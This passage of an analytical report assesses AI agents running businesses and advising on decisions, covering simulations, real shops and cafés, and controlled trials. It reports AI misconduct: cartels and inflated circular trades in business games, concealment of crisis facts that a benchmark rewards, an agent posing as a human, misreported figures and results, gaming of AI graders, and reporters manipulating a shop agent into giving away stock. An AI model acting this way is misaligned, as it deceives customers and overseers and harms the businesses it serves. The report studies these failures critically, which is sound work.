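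Misconduct can be unintentional. In Business Arena, an agent pays a fine whenever it sells a product without the required permit. The first fine is at least $500, and the minimum rises by $500 with each violation until it reaches $2,500, so ten violations cost at least $20,000. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 paid nothing in any run. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most profitable model, paid an average of $2,900, compared with $6,200 for Opus 4.8, about $39,600 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $51,800 for MiniMax M2.5. Fable 5 paid no fines here but formed cartels elsewhere, which suggests that avoiding permit fines and dealing honestly with competitors are separate habits, and that a test of one is poor evidence about the other.

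### What to admit in a crisis

Suppose the appliance manufacturer finds out that a heating element it sold in Brazil can catch fire. Newspapers have reported two fires, but only the company knows the cause. *Crisis-Bench* (Lin, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 invented crises of this general kind. Over seven simulated days, the model being tested decides what to say, which private facts to release, and whether to take steps such as recalling a product or dismissing an executive. A second model, GPT-5-mini, plays the public. It sees only public information and rates each response for accountability, openness, empathy and cost. A formula turns the ratings into a share price, which starts at $100.

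One part of the formula sets the change in public trust:

change in trust = a × (accountability + empathy) − b × (c^evidence − 1) × (10 − accountability)

Here a, b and c are constants, and evidence runs from 0 to 1. The second half penalizes denying responsibility, but if the public has no evidence, c^0 − 1 is zero and there is no penalty. Releasing a damaging fact lowers the share price by making the crisis look more severe, and an expensive recall lowers it too. The formula also penalizes vague answers, but the judge can't see the private facts, so a statement that leaves out the worst of them may still seem open.

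GPT-5.1 ended with the highest average share price, $68, followed by GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B with $64 each. Gemini 3 Pro ended with $45 and Qwen3-Next with $33. GPT-5-mini had the most public trust, but it was also the judge, so this may partly reflect a bias toward its own style.

Lin and colleagues argue that some professions need "strategic ambiguity", and that training models to be open with everybody makes them worse at such work. They have a point about facts that are unconfirmed or merely embarrassing. But a company that knows why its ovens catch fire and says nothing for a week puts people in danger, and under this scoring its silence would count as skill. The game also ends after seven days, before most lawsuits and investigations would begin. A high score is therefore evidence that a model can protect a share price for a week. A test of good judgment would have to distinguish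 facts that a company may keep private from those it has a duty to disclose, and deduct points if concealed facts later come out.

### Would they do it with real money?

All this misconduct took place in games. CoffeeBench's instructions began by telling the agents that they were running a business in a simulation, and added that there was "no human user". When GPT-6 Astra proposed the $12,000 exchange, it based its argument on how "the score" counted sales and stock. An agent that has been told it is in a simulation may treat an inflated trade as a clever move that hurts nobody, much as an honest person may bluff at poker.

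This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the same rules and refused on the grounds that the revenue would not be real. The effect of the extra sentence doesn't settle the matter either. The agents may have stopped because they understood that the trades were wrong, expected an auditor to catch them, or took the sentence as a new rule of the game. Only the first reason would do much to reassure a board about situations its instructions don't cover.

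The pressure in these tests may also be harsher than in most companies. According to the notes *Andon Labs*, which summarise a safety report by Anthropic, the Arena's instructions included a threat to shut down less profitable agents. Real boards dismiss managers who miss their targets, but few tell them that nothing else matters. Real managers also deal with lawyers, accountants and complaining customers, any of whom might stop a scheme early.

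Evaluation awareness could push the results the other way, so a clean record in a simulation isn't proof of good conduct either.

Researchers could measure the effect by running the same coffee market in three versions, telling the agents in one that it is a simulation, in another that the companies are real, and in the third nothing. The code is public, and a 90-day run costs about $124, so 50 runs of each version would cost less than $20,000. They would also have to check the agents' written reasoning for doubts about what they were told. If circular trades were common in the first version and vanished in the second, the Arena's cartels would be less worrying. If the rate stayed the same, a company would have good reason to keep such an agent away from its accounts, however much money the agent made.

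## What happens when AI runs a real business?

In a real business, customers can lie to an AI agent, laws apply that no programmer anticipated, and someone has to move the goods. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, the start-up behind Vending-Bench, let Claude models run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. By November 2026 agents were also running a gift shop, a café and several online businesses. The office shop lost money at first but later made some. The gift shop and the café were still losing money in the latest figures, and the results for the online businesses come from companies that promote the software.

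### An office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month of a shop run by Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for products, kept notes and chatted with customers, who worked at Anthropic. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shop for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, so the supply side was still partly simulated.

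Claudius was good at finding unusual products and refused to sell harmful ones, but it was bad at making money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for a cola that employees could take free from a fridge next to the shop. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After somebody jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid, which caused the shop's steepest loss.

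Claudius also gave Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although they made up about 99 percent of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Agents in YC-Bench similarly broke their own written rules. Overnight from 31 March to 1 April 2025, Claudius claimed to be a person and promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering goods. Anthropic does not know what caused this. It concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

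### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes a much healthier business, run by Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, and there were new machines in New York and London.

The agent now had software for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for an item, and could collect payment before ordering. Before quoting a price for a new product, it also had to check the cost and delivery time with its research tools. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both were more realistic, and Anthropic counts this requirement among the most effective changes. A person still had to approve each purchase.

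Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which lost the shop all the revenue from a sale. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the difference by $64. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence".

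Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same model and missed many of the same problems, so the second caught few of the first one's mistakes, much as pooling similar forecasts adds little. A third agent, which designed and sold custom clothing, was more useful, perhaps because it had a separate job.

These changes overlapped, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better tools or stricter procedures. The customers, Anthropic's employees, had also grown tired of pressing for deals, which would have raised profits even if the agent's judgment had stayed the same.

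A test with new customers suggests that this mattered. Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try the set-ups from both phases. The reporters manipulated a vending agent into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* adds that the free goods included a PlayStation.

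Andon Labs dates the turning point to the end of 2025, by which time the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* ("Why Andon Labs released Pion"), a Japanese summary of the company's account (technews, 2026).

### A gift shop and a café

Andon Labs opened two larger businesses in April 2026. In San Francisco it signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, then gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and the goal of making a profit. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company as saying Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the space. Luna found painters, interviewed and hired staff by phone, and opened a gift shop selling books, candles, chocolate and store-branded shirts. But SFist (2026) reports that Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed to schedule anyone for opening day.

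The founders told Good Morning America that Luna had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold only $2,000 worth. Unsold stock is not yet a loss, but by September Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGate report excerpted on Slashdot. Revenue was far below the cost of running the model. The true loss is probably larger than $40,000, because five months' rent alone comes to $37,500 and Andon Labs also had to pay for staff, stock and decoration.

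Luna's estimates were optimistic. It expected to turn a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders turned out to be right. Luna also calculated that the shop had to make about $500 a day to break even, Accounting Today reports. That figure is too low if it means sales. If suppliers get half the price of a typical gift, $500 in sales leaves $250, which covers only the day's rent.

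Axel Backlund, one of the founders, said that Luna could do each shopkeeping task individually but that "a strategic element" might be missing. The shop's stock is evidence for his view. The SFGate reporter found a hodgepodge of gifts, hardly any snacks and no other customers on a sunny afternoon in a busy pedestrian area. Luna's most strategic decision was what kind of shop to open, and it seems to have stuck with a poor choice for five months.

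The Stockholm café has a similar record. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with a little over $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

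Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames Mona's ordering mistakes on memory, because past orders drop out of the text Mona can hold at one time. Limited memory would explain repeated orders, and a better harness might prevent them. It doesn't explain as well why Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove, or 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Andon Labs describes both purchases in a report quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, until the staff explained that they would probably explode.

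By early May, the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 of its budget left, although much of the spending was on one-time setup costs, according to an Associated Press story in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was still losing money in November, with fewer than ten sales on most days and model fees that equalled or exceeded revenue on many days.

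### Has Skyfall put an AI in charge?

In July, Skyfall AI planned to buy a small software business for up to $1 million and double its revenue within six months. The company announced that people would only sign the purchase documents, set up the AI systems and bank accounts, and file tax and regulatory papers. The AI would oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, according to a Forbes report cited by Gil (2026) in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*.

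On 9 November Skyfall AI announced that it had bought three online businesses and was running them with a network of agents called Steve. It had run two of them this way for just over two months and the third for a week. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the first business's monthly revenue had risen by 127.7 percent, while the second's was still 3 percent below its level at purchase. Skyfall describes the second business as stable after five years of decline.

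On revenue, one business in three has already passed the target. This is the best result for any AI-run business here, but it is weak evidence of judgment. Skyfall's announcement measures growth over a quarter, so some of it may have come before Steve took over. The announcement gives no profits or dollar amounts, so the extra revenue may have come at a loss. The figures also come from Skyfall itself, which is promoting Steve. Skyfall has promised public dashboards showing each business's decisions and results, which would help, though the businesses will stay anonymous.

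Steve also has less authority than the July plan implied. A human owner sets the direction and makes the critical decisions. Before Steve acts, a program checks the action against the owner's rules. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and review anything larger. This is a sensible way to delegate, but it doesn't fit the announcement's description of Steve as "the world's first AI CEO".

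Skyfall plans to spend $2 million on five more start-ups. It could learn much more from its purchases by hiring people to run some of them. It could, for example, randomly assign eight similar businesses, four to Steve and four to experienced managers. There are 70 ways to choose Steve's four, so if the choice of manager made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 70 chance that his businesses took the top four places. Eight businesses would be enough to detect a very large difference, but not a modest one.

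Other companies make bolder claims with less evidence. In Mixergy's *This AI generates $689K*, Ben Cera describes Polsia, a platform whose agents build and run online businesses for $50 a month plus 20 percent of revenue. He says Polsia's own revenue is running at almost $800,000 a year. About 1,330 subscribers would produce that much from the monthly fee alone, even if none of their businesses sold anything. Y Combinator's *NanoCorp* advertises companies that an agent runs "with no human intervention", but gives no results. When thousands of people start such businesses, a few will do well by luck, so the useful figure would be the share of all these businesses that make a profit.

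### Who made the decisions?

On Csaszar and colleagues' delegation ladder, all of these agents are mainly bounded operators, whatever their titles.

| Business | The AI decided | People decided or approved | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop | Stock, prices, discounts | Each purchase, in the second phase | Bounded operator |
| Gift shop | Type of shop, stock, prices, hiring, schedules | Location, lease, dismissals | Mostly bounded operator; adviser on dismissals |
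| Café | Suppliers, orders, hiring | Budget, overall goal | Bounded operator |
| Skyfall's businesses | Routine actions within the owner's rules | Direction, critical decisions | Bounded operator; adviser on larger decisions |

Luna came closest to making an executive-level decision when it chose what kind of shop to open. But Andon Labs had already rented the site, and that decision was the hardest to reverse, since three years' rent there comes to $270,000.

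Accounts differ on how freely Luna runs the shop from day to day. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a page written in Luna's voice, describes dozens of decisions a day, made mostly without human input, and consultations with "the Board" about broken tools, missing capabilities and "strategic uncertainties". The SFGate reporter wrote that people have to rubber-stamp every decision. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that he was almost running the store himself alongside "an AI that has a checklist", though he called Luna a decent manager. A public log of decisions and approvals would settle this. Even by Luna's account, people get involved in strategic decisions.

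Luna recommended dismissing a worker after several warnings, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Headlines in August described this as Luna firing the worker. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). The decision to dismiss the worker looks reasonable but slow.

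### Onions, electrical covers and generous refunds

Some of the most informative failures are ones that nobody would think to put in a simulation. During the second phase of Project Vend, an engineer asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash proposed that the engineer buy 400 pounds elsewhere and that the two sides then settle the difference between the actual price and 65 cents a pound. Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions.

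Even leaving the law aside, the idea Cash had called "Brilliant!" was a poor deal. The shop would have supplied nothing and earned no margin. Its expected profit was about zero, because 65 cents was Cash's own middle estimate of the price, and the shop could have lost money to a customer who knew more about onions.

When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a guard for $10 an hour. That was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. A simulation such as Business Arena can include permits and fines, but its agents only have to learn the laws its designers chose. In Stockholm, Mona often messaged baristas outside working hours, according to PC Gamer. The OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, cites labour rights but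 contradicts itself about whether the café has violated any.

An agent running a real shop can also misread its physical surroundings. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. In a simulated shop, the agent would get a correct list of what is on the floor.

AI models may also behave differently with real customers. Some Claude models avoided paying refunds in Andon Labs' simulations, but the ones in Anthropic's office paid too many. The office agents were older models with different instructions, so this isn't a clean comparison. But Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. That habit may be stronger when a real person is asking. A company that had seen only the simulations might have guarded against unpaid refunds rather than excessive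 ones.

### Losses without a comparison

None of these businesses was matched with a similar one run by a person. Many new boutiques paying $7,500 a month in rent would lose money in their first five months, and the founders never expected the gift shop to be lucrative, so its losses don't prove that Luna is a worse shopkeeper than a beginner with the same budget. Similarly, the office shop's profits don't prove that Claudius became a good shopkeeper, because Anthropic doesn't say whether those profits account for the cost of running the models.

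Publicity distorts the results. The café took in roughly $200 to $300 a day on average in its first few weeks, when many people came because they found the idea amusing. In November, a good day was ten sales, which would bring in $100 at $10 each. The early takings probably reflected curiosity more than Mona's management. The baristas also display Mona's strange orders to customers on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame", and these mistakes may attract people too.

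Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the gift shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. The company does have a product to promote. In September it opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform that runs its businesses, so that others can have agents run their companies too. But it also shows visitors the shop's poor sales on monitors, which makes its account more believable.

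The vending machines offer the cheapest way to compare AI agents with people fairly. Andon Labs has them in several offices, including those of OpenAI and xAI, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. It could randomly assign each machine to an agent or a person, switch them every month, and have both answer customers through the same chat so that nobody knew which was in charge. After a year, it would know whether the agents or the people made more money once wages and model fees were subtracted.

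That would still be a test of shopkeeping. The nearest equivalent to the appliance manufacturer's decision about Brazil is whether to close the Stockholm café after seven months of poor sales. There is no sign that Andon Labs has left that decision to Mona. Andon Labs also wants to see what happens, so it may have kept the café open longer than an owner who only wanted a profit would have.

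## Do managers decide better with AI advice?

An AI that loses money running a café could still be a useful adviser to a café manager. That depends on the manager as well as the model, because she has to ask about the right problem, tell good suggestions from bad ones and carry out the one she picks. If the appliance manufacturer's board asks for the cheapest way to leave Brazil when the loss there comes mostly from bookkeeping, even a perfect answer will do harm. A mediocre model might still help by raising a point the directors had missed.

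A model's own score is therefore a poor guide to the value of its advice. In the Kickstarter contest, adding people's rankings to the best model's brought no improvement. However, randomised trials, which decide by chance who works with an AI, are better evidence of whether AI advice helps.

### Small businesses in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) followed 640 small-business owners in Kenya from May to November 2023. The researchers gave 322 of them an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that they could message on WhatsApp as often as they liked. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 owners got a standard business guide, which almost nobody used. The businesses ranged from poultry farms to fast-food stalls, and the typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a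 year.

Over the next two months, a combined measure of revenue and profit was 0.05 standard deviations higher in the AI group, with a 95 percent interval from −0.06 to 0.16. Judging by the control group's figures, that interval runs from a decrease of about 7 percent to an increase of about 20 percent. The trial did not detect an average gain, but it could easily have missed one large enough to matter to the owners.

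The average also combined different results for weaker and stronger businesses. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses started in the weaker half did nearly 10 percent worse because of the assistant, while those in the stronger half "may have benefited by over 15%". The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. After a correction for multiple tests, the p-values in Otis and colleagues' appendix are 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain.

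The stronger and weaker halves of the owners asked similar questions, got similar suggestions and were about equally likely to change something, but they chose different changes. The weaker owners more often followed generic advice to cut prices or advertise, which can be costly. For example, if a kiosk buys a drink for 80 shillings and cuts its price from 100 to 90, it has to sell twice as many to earn the same profit. The stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. A cybercafé owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

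*How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, attributes the split to judgment. That is plausible, but the study randomized only who got the assistant, not which suggestions they followed. A struggling owner may have good judgment but cut prices because she can't afford to buy gaming accessories.

It is also unclear how many owners in the control group already had AI advice. The appendix reports that 38 percent of them had been using ChatGPT at least once a week, but according to the magazine article, 80 percent of participants had never used generative AI. The two figures can't both be right, and if the appendix is correct, the trial probably understates both the benefits and the harms of AI advice.

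### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) report their experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. Participants saw a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead (the newsletter ARPU gives this time frame). Some then discussed the question with peers, while others consulted ChatGPT (the published summaries don't name the model version). The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and overconfident, and its revised forecasts were less accurate than its first ones. The peer group became more cautious and more accurate.

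The experiment supports the shift towards optimism better than it supports the loss of accuracy. Everyone forecast Nvidia's share price for the same month, so the 300 forecasts provide only one test of which group was more accurate. If the price had jumped that month, the more optimistic group might have been closer. The experiment also needed a third group that reconsidered their forecasts alone. People who hear their colleagues' forecasts tend to move towards the average, which improves accuracy even if nobody offers any insight.

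Other research suggests that the chatbot's advice was at fault. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models expect recent trends in share prices to continue, although individual shares' returns tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and the ranges they gave were too narrow. An executive who showed such a model Nvidia's rising chart and followed its answer would have adopted all three errors.

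### Longer lists under time pressure

In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026) asked 348 people with experience of strategic decisions to compare Kickstarter pitches from two start-ups. The one selling a water-filter bottle succeeded, and the one selling a charging and storage gadget for power sockets failed. Participants watched both videos, listed pros and cons, and said which company would do better. Some had a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes for each pitch. The table shows how many chose correctly.

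| | Without chatbot | With chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 62% | 66% |
| Three minutes a pitch | 54% | 65% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and *Can AI Do Strategy?* concludes that the chatbot did not improve foresight. The study is too small to support that conclusion. Combining the two rows gives 58 percent without the chatbot and 65 percent with it, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −3 to 18 percentage points. To detect a rise from 55 to 65 percent reliably, the study would have needed about 370 people in each group, but the two groups with a time limit had 105 and 71. A larger study would also need more pairs of start-ups to show whether any benefit extends beyond judging one water bottle.

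The chatbot did change what people wrote. Without a time limit, its users covered an average of 9.4 categories, such as costs and market size, compared with 4.1 for people working alone, but they made fewer points in each. They also reported more information overload and felt less ownership of the analysis. They remembered the chatbot's points less well than their own, so the wider coverage may partly reflect copying rather than broader thinking. A board given a long AI briefing could likewise still base its decision on the few points its members had already thought of.

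AI help may also distract people if it comes too early. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a randomised trial with 305 MBA students, found that help from a language model led them to generate more alternatives. Those alternatives had less strategic focus when the help began while the students were still defining the problem.

### Questioning the machine or deferring to it

The design of an AI adviser can matter even when the underlying model stays the same. In December 2024, Camuffo and colleagues (*Beyond Black Boxes*, 2026) asked 976 managers, recruited online, to plan a profitable start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. Each manager wrote a plan alone and estimated its chance of success. They then revised it either alone, with an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot, or with a system of three GPT-4o agents. The first agent sent each message to one of the other two. The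 second proposed theories of how the business would create value, and the third explained and coached. Two experts rated every plan without knowing who had used which tool.

| Change compared with revising alone | Ordinary chatbot | Three-agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's own estimate of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Experts' estimate of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points |
| Experts' quality rating (1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 |
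| Manager's self-reported over-reliance on AI (1 to 7) | +0.37 | +0.18 |

Camuffo and colleagues conclude that AI systematically amplifies overconfidence. Their averages support this for the three-agent system, whose users grew more confident in plans that the experts thought no better. But managers who used the ordinary chatbot raised their estimates by less than the experts did, so their added confidence seems justified. Both effects were small compared with managers' initial optimism. Managers gave their first plans a 63 percent chance of success on average, and those who revised alone raised their estimates by another 5 points.

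The ordinary chatbot also increased users' self-reported reliance more, yet their plans improved. Deferring to an adviser is a mistake only when the advice is worse than one's own idea. However, the experts graded written plans, and GPT-4o may have polished the plans without making the businesses more likely to succeed.

Managers used the three-agent system differently depending on their background. Among managers with PhDs, 64 percent of those using it asked just one question, compared with 34 percent of those using the ordinary chatbot. Their estimates of success rose by 8.4 points, but the experts' ratings did not improve significantly. Managers with at least ten years' experience more often asked the system to evaluate or refine their ideas, and the quality of their plans rose by 0.42 points.

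The paper's table shows these experienced managers' confidence rising by 0.39 on a seven-point scale, more than in the sample as a whole, although the text says they improved "without confidence inflation". Their self-reported over-reliance did not rise significantly. The gain in quality has a p-value of 0.046 and is one of many subgroup results, so another trial should confirm it before a company gives experienced managers one system and PhDs another.

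### Poor advice, poor choices or poor execution?

AI advice could have weak effects because the advice is bad, because people choose badly among good and bad suggestions, or because they carry out good suggestions badly. Different trials support different explanations.

| Trial | Model | Effect of AI advice | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan businesses | GPT-4 | No clear average change; weaker businesses harmed | Poor choices, perhaps poor execution |
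| Nvidia forecasts | ChatGPT, version not named | Less accurate | Poor advice |
| Two start-up pitches | GPT-4o | Slightly more correct picks, not significant | Unclear, perhaps poor choices because of overload |
| Food-waste plans | GPT-4o | Better plans with the ordinary chatbot only | Poor advice from the three-agent system, or poor use of it |

Poor execution can't explain the last three results, because the participants only had to give an answer or write a plan. It could still explain the result in Kenya.

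The effects of poor advice and poor choices are hard to separate, because choosing badly does little damage when all the options are decent. Suppose a good suggestion raises profit by 10 percent and a bad one lowers it by 10 percent. An owner who picks a good one three times in four gains 5 percent on average, and an owner who does so one time in four loses 5 percent. Their combined average is zero, close to the average for the owners in Kenya. If a better model's bad suggestions lower profit by only 2 percent, the second owner gains 1 percent on average without choosing any better. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these trials may understate how much advice from current models helps managers, particularly weaker ones.

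A newer field trial suggests that knowing where to use AI also matters. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, gave 515 high-growth start-ups access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended general workshops on entrepreneurship. The first group found 44 percent more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. Its start-ups were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue.

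Both groups had the same AI, so this trial measures the value of human lessons in how to use AI, not the value of AI advice. The lessons seem to have helped a lot, but the revenue figure needs some caution because the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one start-up that went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue during the ten-week programme, and a few firms like that can raise an average a lot.

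To separate the three explanations, a trial would have to control who chooses a suggestion and how much help the business gets in carrying it out. Researchers could assign businesses at random to five groups:

| Group | Suggestion to carry out | Paid help with carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| A | Owner's own idea, no AI | No |
| B | Owner's own idea, no AI | Yes |
| C | AI suggestion drawn at random | Yes |
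| D | AI suggestion chosen by the owner | Yes |
| E | AI suggestion chosen by the owner | No |

If C did worse than B, the typical AI suggestion would be worse than the owners' own ideas. If D did no better than C, owners would be choosing no better than chance. If AI advice improved results much more when owners had paid help (D against B) than when they didn't (E against A), execution would be the bottleneck. Repeating the trial with an older and a newer model would show how much of any problem better advice can solve.

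Judging by the precision of the Kenyan results, such a trial would need about 800 businesses in each group, or 4,000 in all, to detect a difference of about 12 percent in revenue or profit. The test for execution would need more because it combines four groups. Nobody could recruit 4,000 boards that are deciding whether to leave a country. Researchers could run groups B, C and D with executives in a business simulation, where the program carries out every decision perfectly, but this would not show how well a real company would handle its dealers, staff and regulators while leaving Brazil.

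## How good is AI judgment in open-ended research and professional work?

The head of a research group chooses which problems to study and commits people and computer time without knowing what they will find, much as a board does when it enters a new market. Researchers make these choices much more often than boards decide whether to leave a country. If the experiments run on computers, the first results can arrive in days, so testers don't have to wait years to learn whether a choice was good.

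AI researchers call this skill research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. *TastyBench*, a proposal for another test, groups designing experiments and interpreting their results as "tactical taste", which means choosing how to pursue a goal. A board's decisions are more like choosing which goal to pursue.

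Research is an easier setting than business in some ways. Another laboratory may publish first, but it can't change the answer to the question, whereas a competitor can ruin a price cut by matching it. Research mistakes are also easier to undo than an exit from Brazil, because a researcher who picks the wrong experiment loses only a few days and some computer time. A model with excellent research taste might therefore still make a bad decision about Brazil. Poor research taste would be a bad sign for its business decisions, because the model would be choosing badly even without opponents or lasting commitments.

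### Epoch's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on the work its staff do. In an early trial, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, one researcher tried to hand his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them. A larger round in October 2026 used six models and 11 tasks, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model received about as much context as a new employee and had one attempt, without human help.

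Epoch published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. Epoch graded the work by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent.

These percentages are shares of the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet, and Epoch would hand over a task only at 100 percent. The missing requirements may be the hardest ones. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. Similarly, a briefing paper on Brazil could meet nine of ten requirements and still mislead the board if the tenth was to notice that head office overcharges the subsidiary for parts.

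In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra misread its own results. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager making the same mistake might conclude that Brazilians dislike an oven when it had no sales there because the warehouse never shipped it.

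In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A company could fix some of this with a better harness, for example by requiring three drafts. The preference for their own work is a bigger problem, because a board can't safely ask a model to choose between its own plan and a director's. It is also another reason to distrust tests graded by a language model.

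The finding that no model met Epoch's standard on any task makes the models look less capable than they are. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes every task that models master, models will always pass few of the tasks that remain. Two Claude models also analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not as well as an employee. A new employee who missed the standard on the first attempt would get comments and try again.

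Fable 5.2's 17-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's own work is harder to explain, because the two models roughly tied on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and the gap between the models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average gap would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from 2 to 32 points, so it is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

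Mowshowitz (2026) offers one explanation in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which would not have helped with human graders. However, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the same model came first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. Fable 5.2's advantage may therefore be specific to the kind of work that Epoch does. Two models with the same general score can differ a lot on open-ended work, so a company shouldn't choose an adviser by its general score alone.

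### Faster than the experts

*TasteVal*, published in October 2026, measures results, whereas Epoch's graders had to judge quality. It has eight problems from AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model being tested acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results, and the researcher then designs the next experiment. The second model is the same in every test, which keeps the researcher's programming skill out of the score. Each attempt can use one powerful AI chip for 40 hours, within an overall limit of 120 hours.

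Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each read up on the field for 4 to 16 paid hours and then worked with the same coding model under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

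The score is a compute multiplier:

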